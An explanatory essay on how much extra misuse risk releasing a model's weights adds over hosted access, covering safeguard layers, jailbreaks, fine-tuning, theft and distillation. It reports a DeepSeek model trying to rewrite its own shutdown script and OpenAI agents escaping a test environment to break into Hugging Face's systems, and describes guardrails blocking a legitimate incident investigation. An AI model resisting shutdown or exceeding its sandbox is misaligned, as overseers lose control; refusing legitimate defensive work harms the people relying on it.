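# The Added Risk of Releasing a Model's Weights Instead of Offering the Same Model as a Hosted Service

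## Hosted access, downloadable weights and the comparison between them

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what output the model produces for a given input. A developer can offer hosted access, which means keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run, change and share it. Many people call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, prefers "open-weight" for most of them because their developers don't release the training code and data.

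Whether a developer releases a model's weights or only hosts the model may affect how much harm people do with it. The added risk of releasing the weights is the expected harm if the developer publishes them, minus the expected harm if it offers the same model only through hosted access. Researchers disagree about its size. Some think it is large and permanent. Others think the safeguards on hosted models are too weak for the choice to matter much, and a third group expects the added risk to vary with the model, the user and the kind of harm. Much of the disagreement is about what a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

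### How a hosted model handles a request

When someone types a question into a chat app, the text goes to the provider's servers under that person's account. The provider's software adds standing instructions, runs the model and sends back the answer. The weights stay on the servers and the user sees only the model's output. The provider can intervene at several points in this process.

Before a model receives any requests, refusal training adjusts its weights to make it decline harmful ones. The other protections, called system-level safeguards, work outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a typical set. Classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, monitor conversations in real time, and each is designed to detect one kind of violation. If a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer the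 model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering.

Some misuse looks harmless when each message is read alone. An automated influence operation, for instance, may be visible only across many messages, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This kind of monitoring requires records of use. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and responses.

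The provider also controls the accounts, so it can check identities, limit how many requests a customer sends, issue warnings and close accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The ban total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries the company does not serve, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevented.

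Last, the provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

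### What a download carries with it

Downloaded weights include only the safeguards built into them during training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. A developer therefore cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but someone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. If the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data, the downloaded model also starts without that knowledge. A developer can release a content filter alongside the weights, but users can switch it off. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nonetheless describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

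An affordance is one specific thing that a form of access lets a user do. Weight access gives users five affordances that matter for misuse.

The most discussed added risk of releasing weights is that people can remove the model's safeguards. Switching off an external filter is trivial. Undoing refusals takes some work on the weights, but one person can do it and share the modified model with many others. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that users with few resources don't need to know how to modify a model, because they can download a version whose safeguards a more capable team has already removed.

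Downloadable weights let users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, without anyone inspecting the data or asking what the result is for. Fine-tuning is often used to remove refusals, but it can also add skills the model lacked, so the ability to fine-tune without review is distinct from the ability to remove refusals.

By default, a developer does not see how people use downloaded weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run them: their own hardware, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in serving models. A specialised company at least knows which model its customers are using, and the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it.

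A hosted provider can cap a customer's requests, whereas someone with the weights can generate as much as their hardware allows. Hardware is a real limit for large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end processors even when compressed. These cost about $200,000, not including servers. Users can rent machines instead of buying them, and small models require neither. A reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs on a personal computer.

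The fifth affordance is a copy that the developer cannot recall. Websites that distribute models can delete a file, which is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but deletion does not stop a motivated person from finding another copy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

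Kapoor and colleagues drew up a similar list in 2024, which made wider access a separate item and put all customisation under one heading. The list here separates the removal of safeguards from unreviewed fine-tuning and adds quotas, which makes it easier to see what a developer gives up under the arrangements between an ordinary chat app and a full download.

### The modes in between

Researchers were describing these arrangements well before open-weight models came near the frontier. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" in 2022, in which developers would offer a model's abilities through interfaces where they could enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access,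 API access, downloadable, and fully open. She drew her cases from releases between 2018 and 2022. OpenAI had published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Later that year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues built on this gradient in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) and called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) extended the gradient to seven levels and rated six kinds of risk at each. The rating for malicious use rises with access, but it is based on interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group, not on measurements of harm.

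A developer can grant users one affordance and withhold the rest, and several commercial products now work this way. The affordances therefore have no fixed order, although a gradient that puts every mode of access on one line implies that they do.

With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies training data and the provider trains the model on its own servers. The customer never holds the weights, and the provider can still screen and log use and ban users. Kapoor and colleagues describe these services as more restrictive and costly than working on the weights directly. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning through such an API can override a hosted model's built-in guardrails, so the model may stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Solaiman treated fine-tuning as an optional part of API access, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as a separate level.

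Keeping no API logs can make some serious risks harder for a provider to detect. OpenAI offers approved customers an arrangement under which it retains neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. Safety checks still run, but they judge each interaction on its own. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and it previewed a system meant to find such patterns while keeping its promise not to retain prompts or responses.

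Vetted access restricts who can use the model. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list identity verification and a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic went further with its Mythos model, declining to release it to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses this case to illustrate what a high risk threshold can trigger. Capable adversaries may still get past vetting through front companies, insiders or compromised accounts.

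Developers can also vet the people who download a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes giving the weights of the riskiest models only to credentialed researchers, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit only trusted users. This gives a few people all five affordances and depends on none of them sharing the file. Meta tried case-by-case approval for its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights were online a week after it began taking requests.

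The remaining modes are possible only once the weights are available to download. A third-party host is a company that serves customers an open-weight model it did not develop. To customers, this feels like ordinary hosted access, and the host can choose to screen, log and limit use and ban users, much as a developer would. Self-hosting means running the weights on hardware the user owns or rents.

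| Mode of access | Remove safeguards | Fine-tune without review | Use unobserved | Use without quotas | Keep a copy for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning API | Refusals, sometimes; outside screens stay | No, the provider runs the training | No | No | No |
| API without logs | No | No | Partly: live checks, no lasting record | No | No |
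| Vetted hosted access | Only if the developer relaxes them | No | No | No | No |
| Third-party host | Developer's outside screens are gone; host may add its own | Depends on the host | Hidden from the developer, not from the host | No, the host sets limits | Not through the host, but the weights are public |
| Self-hosting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the limits of the hardware | Yes |

A "no" in the first column means the user cannot remove the safeguards. The user may still get around them with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help the safeguards should have blocked.

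The options in the last two rows become available together. Most people who use an open-weight model through a third-party host may never use any of the five affordances, but a customer banned by one host can try another or download the file. The added risk therefore depends mainly on how many people with harmful aims would move to self-hosting and how much more they could do there, rather than on what the typical user does.

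### What the added risk compares

Written out, the quantity is

added risk = expected harm with the weights published − expected harm with hosted access only

and the model is the same on both sides. This condition is easy to break. Comparing today's best open-weight model with today's best closed one mixes the effect of access with the capability lag, the time by which open models trail. A staged release comes closer to the right comparison. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only at the end, so that one model passed through several modes in turn.

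Both versions start from the same model, but Tse and colleagues recommend judging the hosted one as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and the open-weight one by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Any ability that users add after the download therefore counts towards the added risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits the difference in risk into factors for access, retained capability, throughput, failed detection and leakage. The total is not necessarily positive, because defenders can also run open weights on their own systems and adapt them. Tse and colleagues think this could lower net risk if defences improve faster than attackers gain access.

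People often confuse this comparison with two others that can give very different answers, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a type of fraud would cost its victims $100 million a year if no AI model could help with it, $130 million if a capable model were available only through hosted access, and $150 million if that model's weights were public. The added risk of releasing the weights is $20 million a year. Comparing the open-weight model with a world without AI gives $50 million, but $30 million of that would have come with the hosted version anyway. The other comparison is with a world where another developer has already published equally capable weights. Losses there would already be near $150 million, and a second release would hardly change them.

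Comparing a model with no AI at all shows what the model contributes. It also puts an upper bound on the added risk of release. If an open-weight model gives criminals nothing beyond what a web search gives them, releasing it cannot be much worse than hosting it, unless the hosted version would have actively reduced harm. Comparing the model with existing open models shows a developer what its own decision would change today. To isolate the effect of making the weights downloadable, we have to assume that nobody has yet published equally capable weights.

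The common term "marginal risk" does not distinguish between these comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues define it as risk beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses existing models or other technologies as the baseline. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and less capable AI, and the risk from weights already in circulation. A finding of "low marginal risk" can therefore mean that hosted models are just as easy to misuse, that the model doesn't help anyone do harm, or that someone else had already released an equivalent model.

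The last of these is the least reassuring. NTIA itself warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial rise, even when each increase looks acceptable.

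## The case that releasing weights adds a large and permanent risk

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave three reasons why open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones: guardrails are very difficult to apply, use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He was answering critics such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign it.

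Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed the letter, while some who make the argument have no model to sell. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its study of open models' hacking abilities that publishing the weights of a dangerously capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

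### Losing the outer layers

A harmful request to a hosted model has to get past refusal training, then classifiers, then account monitoring that can end in a ban. Together these layers can work well even if each one misses many requests, provided they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusal training stops half of harmful requests, classifiers stop 90% of the rest, and monitoring stops 80% of what remains before it leads to harm. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 500 would get past refusal training, 50 would also get past the classifiers, and 10 would get past all three layers.

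If the developer publishes the weights, the classifiers and monitoring no longer apply to anyone who runs the model privately, and 500 of the 1,000 requests succeed. Once someone removes the refusals too, all 1,000 succeed. In this example, release multiplies successful misuse by 100, with a factor of 50 from losing the classifiers and monitoring and a factor of 2 from losing the refusals.

The multiplication depends on the layers failing independently. A jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get it past the classifier, which would make the factor much smaller. On the other hand, the example leaves out persistence. Someone who fails 20 times on a hosted service leaves a record and may lose the account, but someone running the model at home can keep trying.

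There is little dispute, even among developers that publish weights, that releasing them gives up control over the model. The American company Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible and that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. NIST, the US standards agency, found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

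A test by the research organisation Concordia AI gives some idea of how much a provider's filters can do. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters a provider would put around it and in 12% with them. The comparison is useful because it used the same model both times, but it measured the model's own conduct rather than misuse by a person trying to beat the filters, so the gap may not carry over to misuse.

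### One modified copy serves many users

Most people who might misuse AI lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but they can download a copy that someone else has modified. The safeguards are therefore only as good as their resistance to the most skilled person willing to share a modified copy.

Copies without refusals are easy to find. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with an ordinary keyword search. The count doesn't measure how many people use them for harm, since they also have many legitimate uses, such as writing dark fiction or testing security.

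One skilled person can modify a released model and share the copy with many users, and the developer can't stop it from working however many people use it. People also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but wide sharing shortens the time a jailbreak works. When thousands of people use the same one, the provider can study the similar conversations on its servers and block it.

Releasing weights can also weaken other developers' precautions. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains that in 2026 the company began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had the same tools. Other companies then published open-weight models whose abilities were only a few months behind. Vetting customers gives defenders time, but only until someone publishes comparable weights. The UK AI Security Institute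 likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

### Faults found after release

Developers learn of new jailbreaks after launch, or find that a model is better at something dangerous than tests suggested. In an example from Brockman's post, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during an evaluation and got into Hugging Face's production systems. The company concluded that it had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, and it tightened its safety requirements. A developer that makes the same mistake about a hosted model can add safeguards, restrict the model to vetted customers or switch it off, but if it has published the weights, it can do these things only on its own servers.

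The harm from a fault depends on how long people can exploit it. Attackers can exploit a fault in a hosted model until the provider notices and repairs it, but they can exploit the same fault in published weights until the model stops being useful to them. If a provider would take two months to notice and repair a fault that attackers would otherwise exploit at a steady rate for three years, releasing the weights makes the harm from that fault 18 times as large.

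Besides halting downloads, a developer can publish a safer replacement, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests as a way to make the old model obsolete sooner. An ordinary business will probably move to the new version, but someone who wants to use the old model's faults to cause harm has good reason to keep it.

Later progress in safety doesn't reach old copies either. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, that today's models will be trivial to jailbreak in ten years, while some of what they can help with, above all in biology, will be just as deadly. The risk a copy adds can fade even if the copy lasts forever, since an old model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as companies patch their systems. The added risk in biology is more likely to be permanent, because there is no equivalent patch for human susceptibility to a virus.

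A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but one that publishes them cannot go back to hosting only. Waiting therefore keeps both options open while the risk is uncertain. Thinking Machines favours openness but also uses this reasoning. It proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group and widening access as evidence accumulates, since a model that is too risky to publish now may become less risky once defences have improved. The drawback of waiting is that researchers and businesses go without the weights in the meantime.

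### Judging a release by its worst use

If copies last and people keep improving them, misuse in the first weeks after a release is a poor guide to the risk. People who hold this view therefore focus on the worst that anyone could eventually do with the weights. If one attack could kill a very large number of people, its expected harm may exceed that of all the everyday misuse observed so far, even if the attack is unlikely.

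Amodei illustrates this worry with biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence of how slow defence is. Papadatos similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

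Some developers already test for the worst case. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more capable than existing open-weight models on chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking tasks.

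DeepSeek, one of the most prominent publishers of open weights, went further in a policy it posted on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek tests every model it means to publish without the safeguards of its hosted service, and sorts the model into one of three levels in each area of risk:

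- A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model needs only the ordinary evaluation.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the frontier, needs a further analysis against fixed "red lines".
- If a model matches or beats the frontier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless that analysis shows an ample margin of safety.

The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it is unclear whether the policy still stands. Even so, its existence suggests that people can think release requires a stricter test than hosting without being hostile to open weights.

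### What the holders of this view don't claim

Amodei would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than ban open-weight models. He says Anthropic has never called for a ban, and he describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also thinks banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

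He also does not treat the size of the added risk as settled. He says that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk, and that testing should show whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one promising method. This is a weaker position than "large and permanent". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and he considers open weights irrelevant to that danger.

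The UK institute limits its warning to models with dangerous capabilities and lists benefits of openness, including private hosting and safety research that needs the weights. Casper thinks the benefits of open-weight models are hard to overstate. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could make these models safer.

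### What the argument takes for granted

Releasing a model's weights clearly removes safeguards. Whether the release adds a large risk depends on several assumptions, some of which may hold for one model but not another.

- The model must be capable of serious harm. In July 2026 the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, on 41 hacking tasks. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models without their safeguards did so on 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat. But in tests by its developer, Z.ai, the newer GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the same benchmark, against 32% for Kimi K3.
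- The layers around a closed model must stop a good deal of misuse that would otherwise happen. If determined people get past them anyway, losing them costs little.
- Safeguards inside the weights must remain cheap to remove. A model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to misuse, and Casper reports that filtering training data has made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods did.
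- Enough people with harmful aims must actually switch to the weights. A modified copy adds nothing if its users would have succeeded through a hosted service, or if they lack the other skills and materials that an attack needs.
- Providers must use the control they keep. The ability to patch or withdraw a model reduces harm only if the provider notices the misuse and is willing to act.
- Attackers must gain more from the weights than defenders do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disputes this. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated.
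- Equally capable weights must not already be public. Thinking Machines relied on exactly this point when it released Inkling, reasoning that people could already download models at least as dangerous.

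## The case that closed safeguards are too weak for the difference to matter

Some critics of closed models doubt that the safeguards on hosted models stop much misuse. If people with harmful aims can already get what they want from a hosted model, releasing its weights adds little risk.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Anthropic declined to join, comes close to this view. It argues that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 270 signatories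 by 3 August.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of how large the signatories think the added risk is. In the letter, they ask the US government not to prohibit open weights, and a company can want that while believing that release adds risk. They also acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. OpenAI signed in the same year that it began reserving its models' hacking abilities for trusted defenders.

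*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is a more academic version of this case. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access may push risky activity out of sight instead of reducing it. He too concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities. So the claim that the added risk is close to zero goes further than either source. It draws on several arguments, and any of them could be wrong without undermining the others.

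### Jailbreaks

Someone who can jailbreak a hosted model has less need of its weights. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

But the added risk of release approaches zero only when the hosted version's safeguards miss nearly every harmful request. Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests would all succeed on downloaded weights. If the hosted version's safeguards miss half of them, releasing the weights doubles the number that succeed. If the safeguards miss 90%, release adds 100 successes to 900, an increase of 11%.

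Block rates for single requests may overstate how well safeguards work, though, because a determined person will try again. If a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, each independently of the others, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after three attempts, and the attacker can't open another, the chance is 27%. The jailbreak argument therefore holds only if retrying is easy or jailbreaks spread faster than providers can block them.

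The suspension of Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, can support both sides of this debate. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on the model after reports of a jailbreak, and Anthropic had to withdraw it. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It then trained a classifier to block the jailbreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government lifted the controls after 19 days.

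Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses Anthropic of making the open letter's argument on its own behalf. The accusation has some merit, but Anthropic's defence was mainly that other models already gave the same help. That doesn't show that its safeguards were useless, and nobody could have imposed the repair on downloaded copies. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also report that simple bypasses worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 in their tests, but never on safeguarded Claude models.

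### Fine-tuning services

Gomes thinks restrictions on weights don't address the real weakness, which is that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. Customers can do this to closed models too wherever the provider sells fine-tuning, and he believes most commercial providers do. Keeping the weights private would then prevent only some of the ways to make a model unsafe.

Fine-tuning a hosted model would be as dangerous as fine-tuning downloaded weights only if the provider blocked no harmful training data and its other safeguards missed what the altered model produced. But a provider can screen the data, keep classifiers running on the answers, or decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models. The argument does not apply to a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune.

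### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything a downloader gets. If the thief posts them online, the developer has in effect released the model, but later and without preparing for it.

The possibility of theft reduces the added risk roughly in proportion to its likelihood. In the invented fraud example from earlier, annual losses are $130 million if the model is only hosted and $150 million if its weights are public. A 10% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at launch raises the expected loss under hosting to $132 million, so the added risk of releasing them falls from $20 million to $18 million. The added risk would be near zero only if theft were almost certain, happened soon after launch and put the weights in many hands.

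A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. If it does, the theft gives the model to one dangerous actor, but not to the fraudsters and amateur hackers who would have used a public download. The argument is much stronger for people worried mainly about hostile states than for those worried about widespread misuse. Gomes also does not treat theft as inevitable, and recommends specialised hardware that keeps the weights sealed while a model runs.

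### Distillation

A rival can also imitate a closed model without having its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. If the rival then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can download some of the hosted model's abilities. This adds to the harm from hosting, because hosting the model gave the rival access to its outputs.

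Accusations of distillation are common and hard to check. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. US officials similarly claimed that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable 5. Masnick (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* because Fable 5 had been available for so short a time.

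Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning and rejects the word "theft", while Amodei, in his post for Anthropic, wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation by companies. But they agree that distillation doesn't fully close the gap, which matters most here. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, and Masnick expects distilled models to be weaker than the originals and to arrive later.

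Distillation therefore seems more likely to shorten the period of added risk than to eliminate it. To eliminate it, imitators would have to copy the dangerous abilities quickly and almost completely, then publish the result. Providers can make that harder. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation attempts and risky requests about hacking and biology, and route them to the older Opus 4.8. Imitators who are caught therefore learn from the weaker model's answers.

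### Other routes for determined people

Gomes's main argument is that if companies and governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. He compares open weights to strong encryption, which the US failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s because code is easy to copy.

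These examples show that people get around restrictions, which few would dispute, but they are weaker evidence about misuse. An employee who pastes a spreadsheet into a forbidden chatbot is not an attacker, and people who can smuggle millions of dollars' worth of chips are unusually well organised. Neither example shows how many people with harmful aims give up, or settle for a worse tool, when they can't get help from a hosted model.

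Displacement to another developer's equally capable open-weight model is also possible only if that model has already been published, whereas the added risk concerns a model whose equal nobody has yet released. That leaves routes into the hosted model itself, such as stolen accounts and front companies, which a criminal organisation may manage but an angry teenager may not. The added risk would be near zero if almost all serious harm came from groups like criminal organisations and the provider could hardly ever keep them out.

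Attackers can also wait for open models to catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker with no deadline loses little by waiting that long, but defenders can use that time to repair their systems.

### Safeguards that stop defenders

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. To work out what the agents had done, the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models behind commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this happened because the guardrails could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.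 The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Clem Delangue concluded from this that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who "obviously don't respect any guardrails", and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the guardrails had made the defence worse. Nvidia's letter likewise calls for defenders to have models comparable to those that attackers use.

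This argument is in some tension with the one about jailbreaks, because the guardrails did stop Hugging Face and so must have some effect. Both arguments can be right if safeguards hinder honest users more than dishonest ones. That is plausible, since an investigator submits raw attack logs openly while an attacker disguises the request. If the imbalance were large enough, releasing the weights could reduce the total harm.

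One incident can't establish that. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test, rather than criminals who had got past a hosted model's safeguards. The case shows that guardrails can obstruct a defender, but it isn't evidence of how much they obstruct attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a much more cautious position than its chief executive has taken since.

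According to The Next Web, Papadatos argues that attackers move faster than defenders and thinks Delangue overstates how many attacks such a defence could stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, adds that defenders need a better model than the attackers have, and need it first, to repair their systems in time. Publishing weights can at most give both sides the same model at the same time.

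A provider can also relax its safeguards for defenders without releasing the model's weights. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar Trusted Access programme, which Hugging Face joined after the break-in, according to TechRadar. Delangue argues that every defender needs such models, "not just a few selected ones". He has a point, because even a company as prominent as Hugging Face was outside the programme when it needed help, and a small hospital is even less likely to have been vetted before an attack.

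The letter's signatories also count outside researchers as defenders, because people who can examine a model's weights can find faults and develop safeguards. On the technology blog Techdirt (2026), Masnick compares this with open-source software, where public scrutiny has historically led to faster repairs than secrecy. The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse, because people who want to cause harm can keep using the unrepaired model. Scrutiny would cancel the added risk only if what researchers learn from the weights prevented as much harm elsewhere as the unrepaired copies cause.

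## The case that the difference depends on the model, the user and the harm

Some researchers and developers expect the added risk to be close to zero for most models and large for a few. Losing the hosted version's safeguards adds little risk if the model can't give serious help with anything dangerous. If it can, those safeguards may be the main thing keeping that help from people who would misuse it.

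For one kind of attack, the added risk is roughly

people who attempt it × rise in their chance of success with the unrestricted model × share of that rise that hosted safeguards prevent × damage per success

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed without AI. If a weak model leaves their chances at 1%, publishing its weights adds no successful attacks, regardless of how good the hosted safeguards were. Suppose a stronger model without safeguards would raise the success rate to 11%, or 100 more successful attacks. Publishing its weights then adds however many of those 100 the hosted safeguards would have prevented, which might be 90 or only 10. People who distrust hosted safeguards expect that number to be small, whereas the view in this section depends mostly on how much the model helps attackers.

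A model may become able to give that help suddenly. An attack usually takes several steps, and someone who can't manage one of them fails however much help they get with the others. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for the abilities that determine whether a harmful outcome is possible. A model can improve for years without adding much risk and then become able to supply the missing step. But different people get stuck at different steps, so across a whole population the risk probably rises more gradually than it would at a single threshold.

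Some developers think their models may have come close to such a point. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help, but if the conditional view is right, access should start to matter with these models.

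### Skill and motive

Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but they are concerned about highly motivated malicious actors.

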